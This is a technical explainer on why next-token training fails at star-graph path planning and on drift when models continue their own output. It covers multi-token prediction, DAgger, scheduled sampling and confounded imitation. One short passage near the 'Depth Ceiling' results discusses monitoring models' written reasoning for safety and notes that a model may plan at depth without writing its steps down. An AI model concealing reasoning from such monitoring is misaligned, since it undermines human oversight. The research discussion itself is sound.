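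| Arms × nodes | Ordinary training | First choice only | Reversed path | Hidden prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To look for the shortcut, the researchers gave each model a random neighbour of the start node as its first step and let it continue. The models followed that arm to its end in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graph with twenty arms, where they struggled to fit even the training data. This shows that the later predictions don't depend on the goal. The evidence that the models fail the task is their accuracy on the first choice. This test alone wouldn't show failure, because a model that always chose the right arm might also follow a wrong one if forced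 to start there.

When GPT-Mini received the correct first step, it completed arms of up to 40 nodes with almost no loss of accuracy, so compounding errors do not explain the result.

In the second column, the model had to predict only the first choice, so there were no later nodes and no shortcut, but it still guessed. Training on the first choice alone therefore seems not to teach the solution, even without the shortcut. Predicting the later nodes could have helped the model learn it, but the shortcut lets the model predict them without doing so.

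#### Reversing the answer

For the third column, the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start. Exactly one connection leads to each node, so the simple lookup now works at every step. This shows that the network can learn the operation it needs and that the task had been hard because of the order in which the model wrote the answer.

Generating an answer in reverse has no drawback if a program can then put the finished answer in the right order. But a car can't drive its route from end to start, and a designer often doesn't know which order would make a task easy.

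#### Hiding the answer

For the last column, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the true path in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then worked backwards, without being told to. On the two graphs where it failed, the task had become too hard. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba on none.

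Compared with ordinary training, the method also sped up learning on three-digit addition, where the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the later digits. Writing the digits in reverse order worked slightly better still.

Hiding the whole prefix suits tasks with a single right answer. When several answers are good, the model can combine parts of different ones, like the model that chose each symbol independently and so could produce "ab" instead of "aa" or "bb". *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) considers the method fundamentally unsuitable for the wider range of generation tasks it studies.

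Masked diffusion models offer a compromise. They learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and generate text over several rounds, so tokens filled in later can depend on those filled in earlier. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models reached nearly perfect accuracy on star graphs, while a left-to-right model did no better than guessing. However, the masked models' training was unstable, and they did not reliably learn to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, a task the left-to-right model handled well.

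### Is next-step prediction really to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan saw their result as evidence against next-token training in general. Frydenlund (2025) replied in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small changes let ordinary decoders, the left-to-right Transformers behind most language models, learn the task.

He first confirmed the failure under easier conditions. His models were trained on 100 million newly generated graphs, so they could not memorise a fixed training set, but they still failed on a graph with only nine nodes. They succeeded on small graphs when the input listed each arm's connections in order, even with other arms' connections in between. A decoder reads from left to right, so part of the difficulty comes from having to link a connection to one that appears later in the list.

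With the connections fully shuffled again, several other changes worked on their own:

- Hiding some of the true earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones.
- Training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order, instead of naming only the next one.
- Training on certain tree-shaped graphs and testing on stars.
- Naming a random node on the correct arm as the target, instead of always the last one.
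- Mixing arms of different lengths.

The last two weaken the original argument most. The model still sees the true path so far and can still predict the later nodes by following connections. Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause of the failure and that designers don't need to prevent the shortcut.

Frydenlund explains that the model needs easier versions of the same problem. If the target is sometimes only two connections from the start, the model can learn a short search and then extend it. The original task also contains these easier problems, because tracing the whole arm includes tracing part of it, but the model can skip them because it is shown the correct prefix. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration", meaning that extra information in the input makes the training targets less useful.

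He also doubts that the task tests planning. In one experiment, the model had to list each arm's first node together with its end node before giving the path. It learned to identify both sets of nodes and to sort one of them, but not to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. To match a first node with its end node, the model only has to follow one arm internally, without choosing between plans.

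All of these changes became less effective as the graphs grew. Frydenlund tested graphs with up to five arms and fifteen nodes per arm, and no method succeeded on all of them. Training conditions also mattered, and random targets worked in only 3 of 20 runs with the original fixed dataset, input order and larger set of labels.

Two of his remedies, hiding earlier nodes and predicting further ahead, are close to what Bachmann and Nagarajan recommended and support the original diagnosis. But the results with random targets and mixed lengths show that teacher forcing alone does not cause the failure. The failure also requires a training set in which every example is equally hard and the revealed answer removes the easier parts. Why the model depends so heavily on those easier parts is still an open question.

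### When the model knows the map by heart

A later experiment by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, makes the original failure look even narrower. They used one enormous star graph instead of a new graph in every prompt. The model learned the individual connections during training, so it stored the graph in its weights. They also trained it to find paths to some of the end nodes, then tested it on the others.

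Next-token training now worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even when the path-finding examples trained the model only on the first choice. That approach had failed when the graphs were in the prompt. Accuracy on unseen paths reached 100 per cent in some cases, and Mamba succeeded too.

The explanation seems to lie in how the models store the graph. Each node has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Nodes on the same arm ended up with similar embeddings, even when they had never appeared together in training. The model can therefore choose the first step by picking the neighbour of the start node that is most similar to the goal, instead of searching many steps ahead.

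The researchers call this geometric memory. It appeared even in models that had learned only the connections and never practised finding paths. The researchers do not fully understand why, since a lookup table would fit the same data and is easier to learn. For the largest graphs, it was important to train on each connection in both directions.

A driving model that has learned one city could therefore succeed where a model given a new map with every request fails, even if both train on next-step loss. The experiment covers only abstract graphs, though, and the paper describes earlier results on this kind of reasoning in natural language as mixed.

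### Training the model to predict several steps

Multi-token prediction keeps the true prefix visible but asks for more than the next token. In a common version, the network has $k$ output layers, or heads. After seeing the tokens up to position $t$, head $m$ predicts the token $m$ steps ahead. The loss at that position is

$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \ln p_m(x_{t+m} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary next-token loss. After training, the designer can discard the extra heads and generate text one token at a time.

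Suppose the correct path is start, A, B, C, goal. At the start node, the first head must predict A, which takes three backward lookups from the goal. The second head must predict B without seeing A, which takes only two lookups. The extra head therefore provides an easier version of the same search, much as Frydenlund's changes do.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Two-token prediction reached 100 per cent accuracy with half a million training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used.

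They then removed the shortcut by using binary trees, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token training began to improve with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the shortcut was harmful. But multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so it must do more than block the shortcut.

Huang and colleagues explain the remaining advantage with a proof for a simplified two-layer Transformer on two arms of three nodes. The second head is trained to predict the end node, which trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then find the connection that leads to that node. Under next-token training, the signals to the two layers are mixed, so neither layer gets a clear one. Huang and colleagues also found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer Transformer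 on five arms of five nodes, though the proof doesn't cover that model.

The gains on other problems varied. In 3-SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
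| 1 | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 64.9 |

The small gain on Countdown may be specific to this setup. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase from 33.1 to 57.3 per cent on its version of the game when the model also predicted eight further tokens.

#### How far ahead is far enough?

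Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, tried four sizes of star graph. Two-token prediction solved only the smallest, and four-token prediction failed on the largest, which had five arms of length five. We would expect this if each extra head shortens the hidden search by only one step.

Zuhri and colleagues instead trained the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, alongside the ordinary next-token loss. The resulting model solved all four graphs. Ranking is an easier target than predicting the exact token at each distance, and it needs only one extra output layer.

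#### The price in next-token accuracy

Training a network to predict later tokens as well can make it worse at predicting the next one. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity on this kind of text rose from 10.52 with next-token training to 10.90 when the model predicted one extra token and 11.00 when it predicted two. The increase from 10.52 to 11.00 is about 0.045 nats per token. Average accuracy on eight standard tests hardly changed, at 58.8, 58.7 and 58.7 per cent.

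Zuhri and colleagues found larger drops in score on some tests with models of 7 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 55.9 per cent with next-token training to 53.1 per cent with four-token prediction. The training objective may not account for the whole difference, because they removed three layers from the shared network to fit the extra heads without making the model larger. Their ranking method scored 57.0 per cent.

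Gerontopoulos and colleagues also try to reduce the overhead. They insert extra "register" tokens into the training text and train them to predict a token further ahead. Ordinary tokens cannot attend to the registers, so the designer can drop them after training. GPT-2 Large solved several star graphs when trained this way. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on school maths problems, the registers raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.1 per cent. The registers make training sequences longer, but about twice as much training with the ordinary method did not produce the same gain.

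Teoh and colleagues train the network to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. With the original limit of 200,000 examples, the trained network found nearly all paths on the three star graphs they tried. Its perplexity on web text was 10.83 or 10.88, so the method reduced the perplexity penalty but did not remove it.

### What follows for large language models

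The star-graph results do not show that language models cannot plan, because Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test large models and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. They conjecture that it could occur in story writing. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent. A model trained on such stories can predict the revelation from the earlier events, so it may never learn that the writer had to plan the betrayal with the revelation in mind. It would then write arbitrary twists and force explanations onto them afterwards.

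Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, and Frydenlund's results make it less likely. Stories vary in length and difficulty, and a large text collection also contains summaries, outlines and simpler plots. These could provide the easier versions that the star graphs lack.

A narrower concern has better support. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps of a search models can learn to carry out without writing anything down. They trained the models to name only the first node on the correct arm, and gave each model graphs of a single length. A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms, which is a generous standard.

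| Model | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|
| Small Transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

The first row is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. An arm of five nodes including the start has a depth of four in this table, so the shortest graphs in the original experiment were one step deeper than the small Transformer could learn.

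The limit applies more to discovering the method than to using it. Large models trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but models trained on depth five could solve some graphs of depth eight. Xu and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Saparov and colleagues in which small Transformers learned searches of at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. This agrees with Frydenlund's explanation.

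Xu and colleagues got a very different result when they trained models to write the path back from the goal before answering. The models solved graphs of depth 20, the largest tested, after about 20 training updates. Each node in the written path can be looked up from the one before, and the finished path includes the first choice the answer needs. Teacher forcing doesn't prevent learning here because the easy rule for continuing the text is also the right way to solve the problem.

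Large language models now often write such reasoning before they answer, so a failure without it is weak evidence about what they can do with it. Xu and colleagues had to switch off GPT-5.4's reasoning to run their test. They also could not fine-tune the model, which dates from March 2026, so its figure of seven is not an upper limit for later models.

They also cautiously conclude that, if models cannot learn long plans without writing them down, people can monitor those plans for safety by reading the reasoning. However, the evidence comes from one kind of graph search, and a model that has learned a method from easier examples may be able to use it at greater depth without writing out the steps.

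Written reasoning helps only if it comes before the decision and breaks it into steps the model can learn. A list of steps that leaves out the hard part doesn't help. Frydenlund found this when his models had to match the first and last nodes of each arm of the graph without writing the nodes between them.

### Finding the real decision

A designer can check for this problem before training by asking, for each step of a typical output, whether someone could predict it from the correct answer so far without understanding the request. The steps they couldn't predict this way contain the real decisions.

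Suppose an insurance company trains a model on its letters to customers. Each letter opens by approving or refusing a claim and then gives the reasons. After "we must refuse", the model can predict much of the rest from the standard wording of refusals. The verdict takes up one or two tokens, but it depends on the whole claim file.

To test this judgement, the designer can again compare the model with one trained without the input that should determine the answer, here the claim file or the goal of a route. With five arms of five nodes each, the lowest possible mean loss without the goal is 0.322 nats. If the full model does no better than this on new examples, it has not learned to use the goal. If it does better, the designer should check whether the improvement occurs at the decision, and compare accuracy there with the rate expected from guessing.

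The easiest remedy is often to change the order in which the model writes its output. The insurance model can write its findings before its verdict, and a program can move the verdict to the top of the finished letter. This makes the output longer, and somebody has to supply findings that really lead to the verdict. If the recordings contain no intermediate steps, the designer can add simpler cases of the same decision, such as claims that depend on a single clause. Hiding parts of the prefix or training the model to predict further ahead requires no new records, but the designer should check how this affects next-step accuracy.

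## What changes when a model continues its own output

The models in the star-graph experiments failed at their first choice, before they had any output of their own to continue. Other failures appear only in free running, when each output becomes part of the input for the next step. One is drift, in which a small error takes the model into a situation its training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another error. Researchers usually mean drift when they talk about exposure bias.

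A separate problem would remain even if the model copied the data distribution perfectly. People in recordings often act on information that the recording leaves out. A model trained on these recordings can continue from its own guesses as if they were based on that information.

### Small errors over many steps

If a model makes an error at 1 per cent of its steps, it completes 200 steps without an error with probability 0.99^200 = 0.134, so the chance of at least one error is about 87 per cent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known version of this argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models that write token by token are "doomed".

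By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing a task falls to one half after about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right, and about 693 for one that gets 99.9 per cent right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress.

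Both calculations assume that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never recovers from an error. Recovery matters a lot. Suppose a driving model leaves its lane with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.2 at each step. It spends about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2) = 4.8 per cent of its time outside the lane, however long the drive. If it could never return, it would have an 87 per cent chance of being outside by step 200.

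Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the assumption that every token matters equally. They propose that a text of $n$ tokens contains $k$ decisive ones, and that the model rarely gets the others wrong:

$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{key})^k (1 - e_{non})^{n-k}$

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless text is 0.004 per cent. If only 90 tokens are decisive and the rest are always right, the chance rises to 40 per cent. But the proposal only removes the exponential decay if the number of decisive tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text, and nobody has measured whether it does. The main figure that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, from Fang and colleagues' work on long contexts, is that about 9 per cent of tokens depend on distant text. If that share stays constant, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 decisive ones, and the chance of getting them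 all right is about 0.01 per cent.

### What theory says about length

Researchers in imitation learning, who train controllers on an expert's recorded actions, studied drift before large language models existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. A University of Washington lecture gives a simplified form:

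$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\hat\pi$ is the model, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $T$ is the number of steps. The model's error rate $\epsilon$ applies only to situations the expert reaches.

The square arises because a longer drive offers more chances for a first error and leaves more steps after it. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and the car never gets back on the road after an error. The expected number of steps off the road is about 0.5 in a 100-step drive and about 2 in a 200-step drive. If the car always returned after one step, the numbers would be about 0.01 and 0.02. The bound describes the worst case, and a task that allows recovery can be much easier.

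*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that training on log loss, instead of counting wrong actions, can remove the dependence on length. If one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$D_H^2(\text{model}, \text{expert}) \le \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ is the number of recordings. $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, applied here to whole sequences. If a judge scores each sequence between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.01$, the model loses at most 6.1 points out of 100, whether the task has 20 steps or 20,000.

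This is compatible with the compounding argument because the error per step can shrink as sequences get longer. A longer recording gives the model more steps to learn from, as long as it uses the same parameters at every step.

The guarantee fails under misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that minimizing log loss can then produce a model whose squared distance from the data grows in proportion to sequence length, even though a much closer model is available.

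A melody with two notes shows how this can happen. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 recorded melodies hold one note throughout, and the other switches notes at a random half of its steps. Suppose also that every available model has a fixed probability of switching at each step. Log loss is lowest when that probability equals the average rate in the data, 0.0005. This model produces a switch in 5 per cent of 100-step melodies and 39 per cent of 1,000-step melodies, compared with 0.1 per cent of the recordings. A model that switches once in a million steps would be much closer to the data, with a switch in 0.1 per cent of its 1,000-step melodies. It has a higher log loss because it assigns almost no probability to the rare melodies that switch often.

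Changing the loss at each step doesn't solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for any objective that adds up separate losses for each step, the error grows in proportion to sequence length in some cases. A different statistical method avoids this growth, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for a simple class of models. These are worst-case results, so a designer can't use them to predict how much a particular model will drift.

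### Text that recovers from a bad start

Early experiments on text found surprisingly little drift. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles, had it continue either real text or text it had written, and compared the next 20 words. If errors accumulated, the advantage of starting from real text should grow with the length of the starting text.

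On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the model scored at most about 1 per cent better when continuing real text than when continuing its own, and this advantage did not clearly grow as the text being continued lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave 3.74 to continuations of 20 words of real text and 3.72 to continuations of 20 words of the model's own text. With 60 words, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. The gap was somewhat larger, about 3 per cent, when raters judged how well a continuation fitted the preceding text.

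He et al. also shuffled the words of the real text. Unshuffled text gave an advantage of 6 to 10 per cent, but this advantage shrank as the model continued writing, an effect they called self-recovery.

The test measures only how much worse a model does after its own text than after real text. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores all earlier words would pass it perfectly and write nonsense. They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, which did better after its own text than after real text. Its developers acknowledged that it still wrote worse than ordinary language models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because people use current models to produce outputs of many thousands of words, often with one right answer.

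### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy and any error is easy to spot. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The prompt supplies the facts and the plan, so the test measures only whether the model can keep carrying it out.

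In the first tests, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered without reasoning beforehand. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just the effect of carrying an old error forward.

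To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer conversation, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that the model treats its past answers as examples of how to respond, just as it learns from correct examples in a prompt.

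This is consistent with the earlier finding of self-recovery, because a Wikipedia article has many acceptable continuations while a running total has only one correct value. Every turn of the conversation also has the same format, which makes past errors an unusually clear pattern to continue.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The system also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. The experiment doesn't show which reason matters more.

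Reasoning also helped models carry out more additions in a single turn. None of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, with at least 80 per cent of totals correct. These models date from 2025, but the effect is so large that a figure for drift means little unless readers know whether the model could reason.

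The researchers then looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents. They judged that it resembled about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent in online shopping, and 48 per cent in household tasks in a text-based simulation. These figures depend on their judgement, and an agent that repeats a failed search may do so for other reasons.

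### Drift in audio tokens

Drift can be much larger in sound than in text. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from speech represented as discrete tokens. The table shows the percentage of words that a speech recogniser transcribed differently from the clean recording, with one row for each of three ways of converting sound into tokens.

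| Tokens | Model sees true earlier tokens | Model sees its own tokens | Own tokens, after extra training | Model that sees no earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

The error rate doubled for EnCodec and DAC when the model used its own tokens instead of the true ones. Not all of this increase is drift, because the true tokens also contain information about the clean speech that the model could not have inferred from the noise. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with a model that saw no earlier output, and the model that continued its own output did worse than this one in all three cases.

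For the extra training, Della Libera and colleagues switched off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the data. This removed most of the increase, but the model beat the version without earlier output only when using EnCodec. They explain that EnCodec and DAC require several tokens at each moment, which makes an error in at least one more likely. If each of four tokens has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 3.9 per cent.

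Long videos probably have similar problems. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues mentioned consistency over long videos as an unsolved challenge, but they did not test it.

### Training on the situations the model reaches

The most direct remedy for drift is to train the model on examples of recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the model acts and an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches. The designer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. If a driving model drifts towards a ditch, the expert's answer gives it an example of steering away, which recordings of good driving may not contain.

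DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a person as the expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. It needs an expert that can answer many questions and a setting, usually a simulator, where the model can make mistakes safely. The worst-case growth under misspecification still applies, because Rohatgi and colleagues' result also covers this kind of training.

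#### Why scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries to avoid needing the expert. At each step of a recording, the program either keeps the true symbol in the model's input or replaces it with one the model has drawn. Either way, it trains the model to predict the next symbol of the original recording. The probability of keeping the true symbol, called $\lambda$ here, starts at 1 and gradually falls to 0.

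The method contributed to a winning entry in an image-captioning contest in 2015. Huszár nevertheless proved that its training objective generally has its minimum away from the data distribution. For sequences of two symbols, with $P$ for the data and $Q$ for the model, the objective is

$KL(P_{x_1}, Q_{x_1}) + \lambda\, E_{z \sim P}\, KL(P_{x_2 \mid z}, Q_{x_2 \mid z}) + (1-\lambda)\, E_{z \sim Q}\, KL(P_{x_2}, Q_{x_2 \mid z})$

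The first two terms are ordinary next-step training. The last applies when the model drew the first symbol $z$ itself. It compares the model's next prediction with the overall distribution of second symbols, because the recorded second symbol does not depend on $z$. This term is lowest when the model ignores $z$.

In the earlier data, half the sequences are "aa" and half are "bb". If the training sequence is "aa" but the model draws "b" as the first symbol, scheduled sampling trains it to write "a" after "b". When training keeps the true first symbol with probability $\lambda$, the model minimizes its loss by repeating the first symbol with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$. This is 1 if training always keeps the true symbol and 0.5 if it never does. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.75, so a quarter of the model's outputs are "ab" or "ba", which never occur in the data.

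In this example, an expert under DAgger would see the model's "b" and answer "b". Scheduled sampling instead reuses an answer that was right for a different beginning. Huszár suggested that scheduled sampling's success in the captioning contest might have come from stopping training before it reached the optimum. The extra training on audio tokens may have worked because the noisy recording largely determines the clean speech at each moment, so the right answer depends much less on the model's earlier output.

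#### Taking errors back or hiding them

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave a language model a backspace action that deletes its last token. They taught it to use backspace by inserting random tokens into the training text, each followed by a backspace. They also trained it on sequences it had generated, using a loss that more strongly penalises output unlike the data than log loss does.

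With this training, Llama 2 7B scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.85 after ordinary training. It wrote more realistic text even though its perplexity was slightly worse, at 7.13 against 6.99. Adding backspace without changing the loss gave a MAUVE score of 0.84, which suggests that most of the gain came from the new loss. In a separate test, the researchers inserted wrong digits at the start of four arithmetic answers. The model deleted them every time, though it did not always reach the right answer afterwards. Backspace suits text that can be revised before anyone reads it, but not robot control, because a robot cannot delete a movement it has already made.

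Hiding old errors from the model requires no training. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, a Gemma3 model carried out the running-sum task for longer. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. In a conversation, the same method can remove information the model still needs, such as an allergy the user mentioned an hour ago.

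Asking models to check their earlier answers helped some Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows mathematically that occasional checks can limit accumulated error, but the result assumes a verifier that is always right. A program that recomputes the total comes close to meeting that assumption, unlike a model checking its own sums.

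### A perfect imitator that fools itself

These fixes for drift may not solve the problem of missing information. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A demonstrator who knows where it is always opens the right door, but the recordings contain only which door was opened and what was behind it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of this example with two boxes, one of which contains a frog.

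A model that matches these recordings perfectly gives each door a probability of 0.5, then gives the prize a probability of 1. Its loss is ln 2 on the door and 0 on the result. No model can get a lower loss without further information.

Now the model has to open a door itself. It draws door 1 at random and then predicts, with certainty, that the prize is there. The true probability is one half. The prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a cause after observing its effect:

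$P(\text{prize at 1} \mid \text{door 1 opened}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$

The 1 is the probability that the demonstrator opens door 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that they open it when the prize is behind door 2. These numbers are right for the demonstrator but wrong for the model, which opens door 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is. With the right numbers,

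$P(\text{prize at 1} \mid do(\text{open door 1})) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$

In the theory of causation, "do" marks an intervention, an action set independently of its usual causes. The model's choice of door is an intervention because it does not depend on where the prize is. Any rule for choosing a door without that information gives the same result, because the probability of the choice cancels.

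Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. In the recordings, the prize's location affects both the action and its result, which makes it a confounder. More recordings of the same kind would only confirm that every opened door has a prize behind it.

The mistake does not always show in text that a model writes entirely by itself. If the model generates both the choice and the result, it produces "door 1, prize" and "door 2, prize" equally often, as in the recordings. But when the result comes from the world, there is no prize half the time, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 0.

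The same can happen in conversation. People who say what is on today's menu have usually read it. A model that has not seen the menu may write that cheeseburgers are on it, then continue as if that statement came from someone who had read the menu.

### When each wrong guess strengthens itself

In a longer task, a self-delusion can stop a model from learning from its results. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others pays 25 per cent of the time. The demonstrator knows which lever is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model must imitate the demonstrator without knowing which lever is best.

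Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as a demonstrator's, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best, compared with any other single lever, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Overall the odds double, so each losing pull makes the model favor that lever more.

| Estimate after pulling lever 3 and winning nothing | Lever 3 is best | Each other lever is best |
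|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| The model counts its own pull as evidence | 33% | 17% |
| The model treats its pull as an intervention | 8% | 23% |

The researchers ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more levers at first and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. The experiment demonstrates the calculation but does not test a trained network.

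### Factual and counterfactual training signals

The corrected calculation needs a causal model of the task, which an ordinary neural network does not provide. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training a network to give the corrected probabilities directly. This requires a set of practice tasks and an expert who knows the hidden information in each one.

In the door example, the prize might be behind door 2. Training then goes as follows:

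1. The model gives each door a probability and draws one of them, say door 1.
2. The expert, who knows where the prize is, names door 2. The model's loss is the log loss on door 2. This is the counterfactual signal, because it concerns what the expert would have done.
3. The expert's answer disappears, and the model's own choice stays in the history.
4. The model predicts what is behind door 1, the door opens, and the model's loss is the log loss on what is really there. This is the factual signal.

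The model's choice does not depend on where the prize is, so the prize is behind door 1 in half of these games. The factual loss is therefore lowest at a probability of 0.5. If the model gets a second try after an empty door, the expert always names the other door, so the model learns to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that, in general, a sufficiently flexible network at the minimum of the loss predicts the expert's next action while treating all its own past actions as interventions.

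The procedure resembles DAgger, but is needed for a different reason. DAgger mainly helps a model that is inaccurate in unfamiliar situations, so its benefit shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert. The counterfactual signal is necessary even for a model that predicts the expert perfectly on recorded data, as long as the expert knows something the model does not.

#### Why recordings alone are not enough

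The method fails at its fourth step when the designer has only recordings and no expert to ask. If the recording has door 2 and the model draws door 1, the recording does not show what was behind door 1. Switching to a recording that begins with door 1 does not help, because the prize is behind door 1 in all of those. A larger collection of recordings has the same bias. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021 and argued that solving it requires assumptions about what the hidden information could be.

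Adding a model's uncorrected output to the training data can make its errors worse. If a model writes many invented menus and the designer trains the next version on them, the new data will reinforce the inventions.

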